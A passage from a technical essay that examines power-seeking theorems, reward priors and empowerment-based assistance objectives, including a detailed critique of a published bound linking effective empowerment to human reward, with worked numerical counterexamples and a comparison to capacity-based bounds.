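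That assumption can also mix two cases. Suppose that with probability q the person has a separate reward for each cup, and otherwise one reward covers them all. The tea machine is then worth 10/11 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. Its average value exceeds the other machine's 2/3 only if q is above about 41%. So the designer needs some idea of which differences people care about, but not which drink this person likes.

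### What follows from ignorance

The usual defence of a broad prior is that an assistant with no information should not favour one goal over another. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that such ignorance justifies three conditions on the distribution of rewards. The distribution should be symmetric, meaning that swapping the rewards of any two outcomes leaves the probability unchanged. It should not rule out any region of possible rewards. And it should give zero probability to complete indifference between all outcomes, because an indifferent agent has no goals. Tarsney does not assume that rewards are uniformly distributed or independent, since ignorance alone justifies neither assumption.

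Symmetry is enough to prove that if K′, the attainable set after the robot's help, contains a relabelled copy of the original set K, then the average optimal value of K′ is at least as high as that of K under every symmetric distribution. Call the relabelled copy πK. The best reward in πK under any R equals the best reward in K under a relabelled version of R, and a symmetric distribution makes both versions equally likely. So K and πK have the same average optimal value. Since πK lies inside K′, the average for K′ cannot be lower. Tarsney proves the corresponding result for choices, that a randomly generated agent is at least as likely to choose K′ as K.

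This condition is far easier to meet than inclusion. When a robot replaced two certain outcomes out of ten with four, only 28 of the 210 possible sets of four included the original pair. All 210 contained a relabelled copy of that pair, so all of them raised the average under a symmetric prior, even those that dropped an original outcome.

Many pairs of devices still have no ranking. Neither X nor Y contains a relabelled copy of the other, because X never produces C and Y produces nothing with certainty. Their order changes from one symmetric prior to another:

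| Reward distribution | Average on X | Average on Y |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 1, the other two worth 0 | 0.667 | 0.700 |
| Three independent uniform rewards | 0.667 | 0.638 |
| One outcome worth 0, the other two worth 1 | 1.000 | 0.850 |

In the first row, the people who want C lower X's average. In the last row, at least one of A and B is always good, so X never fails, while Y gives the bad outcome 15% of the time. X also does better under independent uniform rewards, because Y's errors sometimes replace the best reward with a worse one. This agrees with Gallow's finding that random desires create a bias towards choices that leave less to chance.

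Tarsney proves that such reversals are unavoidable. For any ranking of all possible situations, some distribution that meets the three conditions makes a random agent more likely to choose a lower-ranked situation over a higher-ranked one. The proof compares two options in a case with ten outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets the agent make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.

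Tarsney calls an agent easy to please if it finds most outcomes nearly as good as possible. In the extreme case, nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0, and the agent gets 1 from the first option and 11/12 from the second. At the opposite extreme, one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0, and this hard-to-please agent gets 1/9 from the first option and 1/4 from the second. Distributions that meet all three conditions can come arbitrarily close to either extreme.

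Capacity ranks every pair of situations, so Tarsney's result applies to it, and it also applies to average optimal value under any fixed prior. A designer who wants a complete ranking has to assume something about how easily people are pleased.

### Counting permutations

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER is sensitive to the distribution. If D puts all reward on a dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. They respond by considering every version of a distribution that relabelling the states can produce, and compare this to a vote. Suppose the options at state s include a relabelled copy of the options at state s′. Then, for any distribution, at least as many of its relabelled versions give s more POWER than s′ as give it less. The proof pairs each version that gives s′ more POWER with one that gives s more, produced by swapping the states of the copy with the originals.

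This defence still depends on a choice of prior, because counting the versions amounts to treating them as equally likely. Turner and colleagues say so in a footnote, where they allow that some versions may be more likely than others in practice, and they add that designers usually have prior information about rewards.

Thorstad develops this into an objection with a human example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a robber's values, but that does not show that he could easily have had them. The objection to the counting argument gets stronger when blackmail and murder are added to the list, at −150 and −500. The share of permutations that favour a crime rises from half to 18 out of 24, while Thorstad's chance of wanting to commit one hardly changes. An assistant that treated the 24 permutations as equally likely would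 prepare for him to want to commit a crime three times as often as for him to want to help.

Thorstad objects to a prediction about artificial agents, whose goals may not have been observed. The objection has more force when the unknown goals belong to people, because a great deal is known about what people want. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the theorems from perfect choosers to random ones and to agents that learn from their environment. The results still count possible settings of the decision-maker's goals or parameters, so they do not answer an objection about which settings are likely.

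### Random goals and the goals people have

Some experiments show that random rewards can be useful even when nobody believes they describe anyone's goals. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) trained agents to complete a task while penalising them for changing their own ability to achieve a range of other goals. He explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the early experiments generated these other goals uniformly at random over the states. In one experiment, an agent could reach its target by pushing a box irreversibly into a corner or by taking a slightly longer path around it. Turner reports that the method produced conservative and effective behaviour, although random rewards carry no information about the correct reward.

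This is better evidence for avoiding losses than for seeking gains. Once a box is stuck in a corner, the agent can't reach any state where the box is elsewhere, which lowers the best available value for many random rewards. Detecting an irreversible loss therefore doesn't require an accurate prior. But the penalty applied to gains as well as losses, and to the agent's abilities rather than another person's. The experiments don't test whether an assistant that raises an average over random rewards picks the improvements that people would want.

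People's goals differ from random rewards. Most people who want tea don't care about the serial number on the cup. Someone who wants the heating on in the kitchen probably wants it on in the dining room too, so those two rewards are correlated. Many describable arrangements of a house appeal to nobody. Correlation makes extra options worth less, as with the ten cups, and when only a few goals are common, it matters more which options a robot keeps.

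In a discussion of his draft, Gallow replied to critics of his random desires by asking which distribution they would use instead. This may be hard to answer for an artificial agent that nobody has built yet. For an assistant, the distribution can describe a population of users, and its accuracy can then be checked against data. A maker of drinks machines, for example, can count how many people order tea. The assistant still doesn't know what the next customer wants, but the prior is now justified by evidence about people rather than by ignorance. Building that prior also requires inferring goals from behaviour, which empowerment was supposed to avoid, though only for the population as a whole.

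The prior doesn't have to be exact. If it misplaces at most a share ε of the probability, the true average effect of changing the options differs from the calculated one by at most ε times the gap between the best and worst effects on any person. Replacing the red and green lamps with green, blue, yellow and white ones raised the average by 0.4 when all five wishes were equally likely. The effect on an individual ranged from −1 to +1, a gap of 2, so the average cannot fall as long as the prior misplaces no more than 20% of the probability. Replacing X with Y raises the average by only 0.033, with effects from −0.3 to +0.7, a gap of 1, so an error of more than 3.3% can reverse that result.

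## A claimed floor under average reward: the theorem of Myers and colleagues

A robot needs a prior over rewards to maximise average optimal value. It can estimate effective empowerment without one, from what the person does and what happens afterwards. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* contains a theorem meant to connect effective empowerment to average reward. The guarantee still includes a prior, but the robot doesn't use it in its computations.

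Theorem 3.1 states that for γ close enough to 1 and any β above 0,

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

Here E is effective empowerment in nats, e is about 2.718, and J is the value V_R that a person with reward R obtains alongside this robot, averaged over the reward distribution and the starting states. The inequality gives a lower bound on J.

The published proof does not establish the claimed floor, because one step is false in a simple case. In a world with two states, the inequality either fails or holds only because J includes the reward that someone choosing at random would get. A weaker result about single choices still holds. The checks and examples below are calculations from the published definitions, not published results.

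### The assumptions

The person is Boltzmann-rational. The value Q(a) of an action a is the reward they can expect from taking it now and then carrying on as usual alongside the robot. The theorem allows any fixed policy for the robot, including an obstructive one. Myers and colleagues suggest viewing the robot and the person as seeking an equilibrium, in which the robot raises empowerment given how the person acts and the person responds to the robot.

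The "skill coverage" assumption makes the reward distribution uniform over a simplex, which is the set of all lists of non-negative numbers, one per state, that add up to 1. For two states, the lists are (u, 1 − u), with every u between 0 and 1 equally likely. For three states, the lists form a triangle in which every point is equally likely. Multiplying each number by 1 − γ gives the reward per step, so a person who stays in one state forever collects a total discounted reward equal to that state's number. This scaling keeps total value between 0 and 1 whatever the horizon.

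With rewards of this kind, each state's number tends to be small in a large world. With n states, the average number is 1/n and the largest is on average (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n, which is 0.75 for two states but only about 0.05 for a hundred. The prior also depends on how the designer lists the states, as in the example of the ten cups of tea.

Myers and colleagues also let the distribution stand for a set of skills the person may try out. They add that the argument works for other priors, but would then need a correction term that favours the states people are more likely to value. They don't derive this term.

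The last assumption is ergodicity. As printed, it requires only that for some pair of policies, every state has a positive probability of occurring after the start. The proof uses a stronger condition, that every state stays reachable under the policies in use. If a person must enter one of two rooms and can never leave it, the printed condition holds but the stronger one fails. Both hold in a world that keeps resetting to a random state.

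### What the floor would promise

Rearranged, the theorem reads

J ≥ (e/β) × √E

If √E is 0.1, the floor is 0.27 at β = 1 and 0.027 at β = 10. So for a given amount of empowerment, the floor falls as the person gets better at choosing, even though better choices normally bring more reward. For a perfect chooser, β is infinite and the floor is zero.

A floor under reward still allows reward to fall, so empowerment can also rise while reward falls. Suppose a person wants either the red or the green lamp, with equal probability, and each button on a panel lights both. The person always gets the lamp they want, and their effective empowerment is zero. A robot then rewires the panel so that each button lights only one lamp. To an onlooker who doesn't know which lamp the person wants, effective empowerment has risen to one bit, or 0.69 nats. But at β = 1 the person now gets the right lamp only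 73% of the time.

The formula would put the floor for the new panel at 2.718 × √0.69 = 2.26, more than twice the highest possible reward. This doesn't refute the theorem, which applies only when γ is close to 1 and outcomes far beyond the next lamp count, but it shows that the floor can fail without that condition. Since J is at most 1, the theorem implies that E is at most (β/e)², which is 0.135 nats at β = 1. That limit covers the whole discounted future, yet one random press at a working panel generates five times as much if the outcome is the next lamp.

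The bound on E is tighter in larger worlds. With a million states, average reward can't exceed the best state's 0.000014, so at β = 1 the theorem can hold only if E is below about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ nats. The inequality can be true only when effective empowerment is close to zero, and the proof starts by taking a limit in which it approaches zero.

### Lemma B.1: from influence to evidence

The proof has three lemmas. Lemma B.1 states that as γ approaches 1, the information a block of actions carries about the future state is at most the information it carries about the reward:

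I(S⁺; actions) ≤ I(R; actions)

A fixed reward and the robot's policy together determine how the person behaves, and therefore the share of time they spend in each state in the long run. As γ approaches 1, the sampled future state S⁺ lies further in the future, and the effect of any particular action on it dies out. In the limit, the person's actions carry information about S⁺ only through what they reveal about the reward, so the lemma follows from the data-processing inequality.

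For example, an onlooker who sees someone turn towards the kitchen learns that they probably like the kitchen, and can predict that they will often be there next month. But today's turn does not cause them to be there next month.

The lemma is correct in a finite world where every state stays reachable, because the limit removes the direct influence of actions on what happens, which is what empowerment was supposed to measure. Over short horizons, the inequality is usually reversed. For example, if someone presses a working panel at random, their presses carry 0.69 nats of information about the next lamp and none about their reward.

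Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general relation for interactions of fixed length. The total influence of actions on the course of events, measured as information flow, equals the information that the course of events reveals about the goal plus the influence that the goal does not explain, which they call "goal-blind influence". Since goal-blind influence is never negative, total influence over a fixed stretch of time is at least as large as the information about the goal. Lemma B.1 reverses this order because it concerns a single state so far away that goal-blind influence no longer reaches it.

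### Lemma B.2: how far a Boltzmann-rational choice is from random

Lemma B.2 concerns the entropy of a softmax, the rule by which a Boltzmann-rational person chooses. If k actions have values between 0 and 1, then

entropy ≥ ln k − (β/e)²

A uniformly random choice among k options has entropy ln k, so the lemma limits how far β can move the person away from random choice. For two options with values 1 and 0 at β = 1, the probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269, and the entropy is 0.582 nats. This is 0.111 below ln 2 = 0.693, within the lemma's limit of 0.135.

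The lemma is true, but the published derivation wrongly assumes that entropy is lowest when one action is worth 1 and all the others 0. With a hundred actions at β = 1, that pattern lowers the entropy by only 0.01 nats, whereas making fifty actions worth 1 and fifty worth 0 lowers it by 0.111 nats.

A different argument closes the gap by raising the rationality coefficient gradually from 0 to β. At each level b, the entropy falls at a rate of b times the variance of the values under the current choice probabilities. The values lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most 1/4, and the total entropy loss is at most the integral of b/4 from 0 to β, which is β²/8. Since 1/8 = 0.125 is smaller than 1/e² ≈ 0.135, the lemma follows.

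### Lemma B.3: where expected gain replaces range

Lemma B.3 is supposed to turn information into reward. The information between reward and actions equals the entropy of the actions minus their entropy once the reward is known. The entropy of the actions is at most that of a random choice, so Lemma B.2 limits this information to (β/e)² when values range from 0 to 1. For a narrower range, the limit is (β × range/e)².

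The proof then puts the person's expected gain over a random action in place of the range:

I(R; actions) ≤ (β × expected gain/e)²

This is inequality (28), and Lemma B.2 doesn't support it. Suppose one of two buttons is worth 1 and the other 0, each is equally likely to be the good one, and β = 1. The information on the left side is 0.111 nats. The person averages 0.731 and pressing at random averages 0.5, so the gain is 0.231 and the right side is (0.231/2.718)² = 0.0072. The inequality fails by a factor of about 15.

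Squaring the range of values changed nothing, because the range was 1. The expected gain is usually much smaller than the range, so squaring it makes it smaller still. When β is small, the information grows roughly in proportion to β times the gain, not to the square of that product.

The last step of the lemma drops the random presser's reward from the right side, which leaves the person's whole expected value instead of their gain over a random presser. Reward that a random presser would also get therefore counts towards the floor. In the example, this raises the bound to (0.731/2.718)² = 0.072, still below 0.111.

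The lemma also treats blocks of actions incorrectly. For K + 1 steps with two actions each, there are 2^(K+1) sequences, but the proof bounds their entropy by the logarithm of 2K. With eleven steps, this gives a bound of 3.0 nats instead of the correct 7.6. Lemma B.2 would also require the person to choose whole sequences by a single softmax, which a person who makes a separate softmax choice at each step doesn't do. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adapts the theorem to software agents and assumes that the agent chooses whole sequences by a single softmax. That assumption removes the mismatch in the choice rule, but not the problem with the expected gain.

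To complete the proof, Myers and colleagues combine the lemmas. They use the chain rule for mutual information to argue that E, the discounted sum of the information in single actions, is at most the information in a block of actions. They then use Lemma B.1 to convert the block's information into information about the reward, and Lemma B.3 to convert that into J. However, the chain rule splits the information in a block into contributions from single actions only when every contribution concerns the same future state. In the definition of effective empowerment, each action has its own future state, counted from the step at which the person acts.

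### A world with two rooms

The theorem could still be true even though its proof contains a false step, so the inequality itself needs a test. Suppose the world has two states, a left room and a right room. At each step the person picks which room to be in next, and the robot has no effect. Let γ = 0.99 and β = 1, and let the numbers for the left and right rooms be u and 1 − u, with u uniform between 0 and 1.

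The rooms differ in value by at most γ(1 − γ) = 0.0099, because one step is only about a hundredth of the discounted future. A person with β = 1 therefore picks the better room at most 50.25% of the time. Because rewards are normalised and β is fixed, each choice matters less as γ approaches 1, which is the limit where the theorem applies. Near that limit, the person chooses almost at random and hardly pursues their reward.

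Effective empowerment is also small. The sampled future state is the next room with probability 1%, and otherwise a later room that is almost independent of the current choice. Learning the choice therefore shifts the odds for the future room from 50:50 to 50.5:49.5, which amounts to 2 × 0.005² = 0.00005 nats. The discounted sum over all steps is a hundred times this, so E = 0.005 and √E is about 0.07. (The chain-rule step fails here too, since all the person's future actions together carry only 0.0025 nats about any one future room.)

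Whether the inequality holds depends on where the zero of the reward scale lies. Myers and colleagues describe their prior as having zero mean and also state that J lies between 0 and 1. The formula they print for skill coverage, Equation 7, fits neither description. It requires (R + 1/n) × 1/(1 − γ) to be uniform on the simplex, where n is the number of states. If U is the list of numbers from the simplex, this gives

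R = (1 − γ)U − 1/n

In the two-room world, every reward then lies between −0.50 and −0.49, and J is about −49.5. The formula probably has a bracket in the wrong place. If R/(1 − γ) + 1/n is uniform on the simplex, then R = (1 − γ)(U − 1/n), which does have zero mean but makes some values negative. Values range from 0 to 1 only if the rewards are unshifted, with R = (1 − γ)U.

Adding a constant to every reward changes none of the person's choices, so √E is the same in all three cases:

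| Rewards | J | (β/e) × J | √E | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation 7 as printed | −49.5 | −18.2 | 0.07 | fails |
| Zero mean | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.07 | fails |
| Unshifted, values from 0 to 1 | 0.5008 | 0.18 | 0.07 | holds |

The zero-mean figure comes from J = βγ²(1 − γ)/12. The person leans towards the better room by β/4 times the difference in value, and the average of (2u − 1)² is 1/3, so the constant factor is 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12.

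The theorem would be more useful if it held for zero-mean rewards, because anyone who ignores their own reward then averages exactly zero, and J measures what the person gains by acting on their wishes. But the inequality fails for these rewards by a factor of more than 200, and the factor grows with the horizon. As γ approaches 1, √E shrinks like the square root of 1 − γ, while J shrinks like 1 − γ.

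The last step of the published proof goes from an inequality between limits to the same inequality for every sufficiently large γ. This step can fail when the two limits are equal, because either side may be larger before the limit. In this world both limits are zero, and the theorem fails for every γ close to 1.

More rational people can satisfy the zero-mean inequality over moderate horizons. At β = 20 and γ = 0.99, the right side is 0.12 and the left about 0.07. But at γ = 0.999, the right side is 0.012 and the left 0.022, so the inequality fails again. The theorem requires γ to be large enough, but in this case the inequality fails if γ is too close to 1.

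With unshifted rewards, the inequality does hold for γ close to 1, but the person's J is 0.5008, barely above the 0.5 they would get by tossing a coin at every step. The same happens in any finite world where every state stays reachable. For a fixed β, as γ approaches 1, effective empowerment shrinks towards zero and J approaches 1/n, the reward of a random chooser. The theorem then guarantees only that the person does about as well as chance, and raising empowerment does not improve that.

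Even this version needs a long horizon. At γ = 0.9, the discount factor Myers and colleagues normally used to train their assistant, √E in the two-room world is 0.22 and the right side is 0.19, so the inequality fails.

### If the reward includes a bonus for randomness

Myers and colleagues also call J a "soft" value, a term from a branch of reinforcement learning that rewards agents for keeping their choices random, but their formula for J contains no such bonus. Song and colleagues include one in their version of the theorem. At each step, the agent receives −(1/β) ln π(a | s) on top of the reward, where π(a | s) is the probability of the action it took. On average, this bonus equals the entropy of the agent's choice divided by β.

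In the two-room world the bonus is 0.69 per step, for a discounted total of 69. No room can contribute more than 1 in ordinary reward, and acting on one's wishes adds only 0.0008. The inequality holds easily because the bonus makes up nearly all of the right side. An agent would receive the full bonus even in a world where every action had the same effect, so a lower bound on a total that includes the bonus gives no useful lower bound on what the person actually wants. Song and colleagues nevertheless describe the result in their main text as a lower bound on mean discounted reward, without mentioning the bonus.

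Song and colleagues also define effective empowerment as an average over visited states, whereas Myers and colleagues use a discounted sum. Averaging reduces √E in the example to 0.007, but at β = 1 that is still more than twenty times the right side for zero-mean rewards without the bonus.

### Later versions and the authors' own reading

Myers and colleagues posted the paper on 4 November 2024 and revised it on 7 November and again on 16 January 2025. There is no correction in the version history, and the latest version has the same proof as the one in the NeurIPS proceedings. In the checklist that the conference requires with each paper, they answered yes when asked whether every theoretical result has a complete and correct proof.

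Later work has adopted the theorem without proving it again. Song and colleagues sketch the argument and refer to the original for the details, but then treat the link between empowerment and reward as a hypothesis to test on software agents. Ellis and colleagues cite the original paper when they describe the empowerment objective as a proxy for the person's reward function.

Myers and colleagues present the floor as a result about average reward, under stated assumptions and for long horizons, which is a more limited claim than "more control means more reward". They conclude that effective empowerment is a meaningful proxy for reward under those conditions. The theorem motivates their training method, which estimates effective empowerment and raises it without using the inequality. The flaws in the proof therefore do not affect the method's measured results, but they do remove one reason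 to expect those results in new settings.

The proof also has a sound idea behind it. If a person's actions depend on what they want, the actions must differ in value to that person, and someone who tends to pick the more valuable ones does better than chance. This can be proved exactly for a single choice.

### What survives: a bound for one choice

Let A be the action that a Boltzmann-rational person chooses among k available ones. Then

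I(R; A) ≤ β × (expected value of the chosen action − expected value of a random action)

For the proof, fix a reward and let p(a) be the probability of action a. The softmax rule means that ln p(a) equals βQ(a) minus a constant. Let u be the uniform distribution, which gives each action probability 1/k. With natural logarithms, the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between p and u add up to

D(p ‖ u) + D(u ‖ p) = Σ (p(a) − 1/k) × ln(p(a)/(1/k)) = β × Σ (p(a) − 1/k)Q(a)

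The constants cancel because both distributions sum to 1. The final sum is the person's expected gain over a random action. Since D(u ‖ p) is never negative, D(p ‖ u) is at most β times this gain.

The last step is to average over rewards. The mutual information I(R; A) is the average divergence of p from the overall frequency with which people choose each action. Replacing that frequency with any other distribution, including u, cannot lower the average. So I(R; A) is at most the average of D(p ‖ u), which is at most β times the average gain.

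For the two buttons worth 1 and 0 at β = 1, the divergences are 0.111 and 0.120 nats. Their sum, 0.231, is exactly β times the gain and is larger than the information, which is 0.111. Inequality (28) gave 0.0072.

This bound holds without assuming a uniform prior, ergodicity or a limited range of values. It also holds at each step of a longer interaction, given the history so far, if the gain is defined as how much better the person's actual choice at that step is than a random one, with their usual behaviour afterwards. Rearranging the bound gives a real floor on the gain, I(R; A)/β, which falls as β rises, as in the original theorem.

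But the bound uses I(R; A), which measures how strongly a person's choices depend on their wishes, while effective empowerment measures how strongly outcomes depend on those choices. The random presser has high effective empowerment but an I(R; A) of zero. Only Lemma B.1 connected the two quantities, and only in the limit where direct influence disappears. A robot also cannot estimate I(R; A) from actions and states alone, because it would need some information about the rewards of the people it observes.

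Like the guarantee for every reward, the bound depends on the person knowing what the actions do. If someone secretly swaps the wires, a button press reveals just as much about the person's wish as before. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that the information between goals and events stays the same when an interface gives each person the outcome that someone else wanted. The Boltzmann assumption excludes such cases because it ties the probability of each action to its actual value.

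Even a correct floor under the gain can rise while the person's reward falls. When the robot rewired the panel on which each button had lit both lamps, the gain over random pressing rose from 0 to 0.231, and the information between wish and action rose from 0 to 0.111 nats, but the person's reward fell from 1 to 0.731. The gain rose because the rewiring made wrong choices worse, which cut a random presser's reward even further, from 1 to 0.5.

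## Channel capacity as a ceiling on goal attainment

The theorem of Myers and colleagues was meant to give a lower bound on reward in terms of influence. An inequality in the other direction does have a complete proof, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give as a chain of inequalities. A person who can reliably attain any of many different goals must be able to make many different things happen, so channel capacity limits how reliably they can attain those goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also give two counterexamples in which information flows freely but the person attains nothing they want. Calculations without a named source are again illustrative.

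### Capability, individual power and goal revelation

In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' model, the person holds one of N possible goals for a fixed number of steps. A goal is a condition on the course of events, such as entering a certain room. The robot knows the list of goals but not which one the person holds, and an onlooker considers all N equally likely. The main result also assumes that no course of events satisfies two goals. When the goals are places the person could visit in turn, they count only the first one reached.

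Goal-attainment capability, C(g), is the probability that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it, discounted for delay if delay matters. The robot calculates C(g) for every goal on the list, including goals the person doesn't hold. The calculation uses how the person would actually behave, so their mistakes lower C(g).

Individual power combines the capabilities into one number:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

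The exponent ζ is at least 1, and a larger ζ gives more weight to goals the person can attain reliably. Someone who can attain any of four goals with certainty has an individual power of 2 bits. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, their power falls to 1.85 bits for ζ = 1 and 1.70 bits for ζ = 2.

Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and the course of events. It measures how much an onlooker learns about that goal by watching what happens. It is zero if the person behaves the same way whatever their goal is, or if their actions have no effect.

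### From success to capacity

Suppose the onlooker guesses that the person wanted whatever they got. If people attain their goals 90% of the time, the guess is right at least 90% of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts this success rate into a limit on the onlooker's remaining uncertainty. The onlooker may not know whether the guess was right and, if it was wrong, which of the other N − 1 goals the person held. For an error rate e,

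remaining uncertainty ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(N − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability e. With four goals and an error rate of 10%, the limit is 0.47 + 0.16 = 0.63 bits. The onlooker started with 2 bits of uncertainty, so goal revelation is at least 1.37 bits. If people succeed only 25% of the time, the limit is 2 bits and the floor is zero, because a random guess would do as well.

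Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write this floor as a function B of individual power. They use 2^I/N as the success rate. With ζ = 1 and no discounting, this rate is exactly the average over the goals. A larger ζ or a discount reduces the rate, so the floor is still valid but lower. In the example, the floor falls from 1.37 bits to 1.00 for ζ = 2.

The next step in the argument relies on the robot not knowing the goal. The goal can then affect events only through the person's actions, so events can't contain more information about the goal than those actions contribute. Directed information measures this contribution. At each time step, it counts only what the actions so far tell us about the next state beyond what earlier states already told us. Ordinary mutual information is unsuitable because it also counts people's reactions to events. For example, someone who calls out the colour of each traffic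 light shares mutual information with the lights, but the directed information from the calls to the lights is zero because the calls don't influence them.

Empowerment is the largest directed information that any behaviour could produce, and the person's real behaviour is one of the candidates. The whole chain is therefore

B ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

Empowerment here covers the whole course of events, and each action may depend on what has happened so far. It is therefore never smaller than the original measure, which covers only the final state after a fixed sequence of actions.

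The chain implies that empowerment limits how reliably a person can attain their goals. To be certain of attaining whichever of N separate goals they have, a person needs at least log₂ N bits of empowerment. With sixteen goals, the average success rate is at most 49% with one bit, 71% with two and 88% with three, and certainty requires four. No tighter limit is possible, because some channels reach this one. For example, sixteen buttons have a capacity of one bit if each produces its own outcome 49% of the time and otherwise one of the other fifteen at random.

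A person needs no empowerment to get something that happens anyway. On the panel where each button lights both the red and the green lamp, everyone succeeds and capacity is zero. This is consistent with the chain because the two goals overlap. For overlapping goals, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove another floor, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often people attain the goal they pursue and how often a goal picked at random would be satisfied. On this panel, both rates are 100%, so the floor is zero. If there are four goals, people attain theirs 90% of the time, and two of the four are typically satisfied, the rates are 90% and 50% and the floor is 0.53 bits.

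A company could estimate both rates from its logs if the logs record what each user was trying to do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the divergence to monitor a deployed system but not to train one, because rewarding a system for its score on a measure makes the measure unreliable. The divergence is also positive when people succeed less often than chance, so anyone monitoring it has to check which rate is higher.

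Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, drafted the text and carried out the derivations, and that Google's Gemini and other instances of Claude looked for errors. The chain combines standard inequalities, and a reader can check both counterexamples by hand.

### A board of switches that nobody needs

In the first counterexample, a person stands in a hub surrounded by four rooms and wants to enter one of them. They also have a board with seven switches. At each of three steps, the person can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait. The robot can either keep the board working and block the rooms, or open the rooms and freeze the board.

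While the board works, each step has eight possible outcomes, since either one of the seven switches flips or nothing changes. Three steps therefore allow 8³ = 512 sequences of events, or 9 bits of empowerment, but the person can't attain any of the goals. With the rooms open, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or stay in the hub. This allows only 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits, but the person can attain every goal with certainty. Choosing a room takes only 2 of the 3.70 bits. The rest concerns timing, and none of the goals depends on that.

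| Robot's policy | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board works, rooms blocked | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Rooms open, board frozen | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

A robot that maximises capacity therefore blocks the rooms whenever the board has more switches than there are goals, and its preference for doing so grows with every added switch or step. The result also holds if we count only final states instead of whole courses of events. The board has 64 possible settings, or 6 bits, while the open rooms give five possible positions, or 2.32 bits.

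The example is artificial, but most environments contain far more detail than anyone's goals do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. An assistant that counts every distinguishable state will find most of its opportunities to raise empowerment in such details.

Csaky's working draft *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about an agent's own empowerment, with an example in which a robot gains full control of a light switch but never learns the position of a hidden latch. Csaky also works out when one objective can safely replace another. If a robot picks the best option by one measure, its loss on another measure is at most the amount by which the difference between the two measures varies across the available options. In the example with the board, empowerment exceeds goal revelation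 by 9 bits under one policy and by 1.70 under the other. The difference varies by 7.3 bits, so the bound allows the loss of all 2 bits of revelation. The chain fixes the order of the measures in each state, but it doesn't limit how much the gaps between them vary across states.

### An interface that gives people the wrong thing

The other counterexample, which concerns goal revelation, has two possible goals and an interface that 90% of the time delivers the one the person pursues. The other 10% of the time, it fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. An onlooker learns the goal when the interface works and nothing when it fails, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

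Now suppose someone swaps the wiring, so that a person who pursues either goal gets the other one 90% of the time and never gets the one they pursued. The floor B depends on success, so it drops from 0.53 bits to zero. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, because an onlooker who knows about the swap can still infer that the person wanted the opposite of what they got. Capacity also stays at 0.9 bits, because swapping the labels on two buttons doesn't change how much anyone could signal with them.

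No formula based on mutual information alone can distinguish the two interfaces. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that only measures of whether people get what they pursue can support a guarantee about attainment. They cite earlier work on assistive interfaces that met the same problem with shuffled key bindings. That work added a reward for commands that depend closely on the situation, assuming that people give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface. The added reward helps only if confusion makes people erratic, so it does not help when someone confidently keeps pressing the familiar but wrong key.

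### How often the measures agree in random states

Both counterexamples are built to fail, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state, the person has eight actions, each with its own randomly drawn probabilities for five possible outcomes. Each outcome is one of the five goals, and the person always picks the action most likely to produce the one they want. The robot has to work out which of the 50 states would be best for the person.

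The chain held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Directed information equalled goal revelation because this person never acts at random once their goal is given. Individual power averaged 1.228 bits, and a state with exactly that value has a success rate of about 47%.

Most of the onlooker's initial 2.32 bits of uncertainty remained. Noise in the outcomes accounted for 1.687 bits. Another 0.138 bits remained because, in a third of the states, the same action was best for two or more goals, so even a perfect interface could not have shown which of those goals the person held.

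Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was 0.751 for empowerment and goal revelation, 0.619 for goal revelation and the floor, and 0.581 for empowerment and the floor, which means that empowerment and the floor order about 79% of pairs the same way. Agreement fell as the problems grew. For empowerment and goal revelation, τ was 0.863 with three goals and four actions, and 0.700 with eight goals and twelve actions.

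Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, which understates the agreement, since two random picks among 50 states would match only 2% of the time. Many of the disagreements were also small. On average, the state with the highest floor ranked at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, and the state with the highest goal revelation ranked at the 98th percentile for empowerment. An assistant that maximises empowerment needs the converse to hold, meaning that a state with the highest empowerment also ranks near the top for attainment.

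As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stress, the simulation's design favours agreement between empowerment and goal attainment. Every outcome is somebody's goal, so there are no irrelevant outcomes to control, and the person knows which action is best for each goal, so the controls are never confusing. Adding either problem could reduce the agreement to zero. The person also makes no mistakes and acts only once. The simulation therefore supports using empowerment as a rough guide only where a designer has already excluded both problems.

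### Influence that reflects the goal and influence that does not

The chain also helps explain why effective empowerment failed to set a useful floor under reward. Directed information measures total influence, so it is the sum of the two parts from the discussion of Lemma B.1:

directed information = goal revelation + goal-blind influence

The goal-blind part can come from mistakes, experiments or tossing a coin.

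Suppose half of all Boltzmann-rational users of the working panel want each lamp, and the right lamp is worth 1.

| β | Success rate | Total influence | Goal-blind part | Goal-reflecting part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
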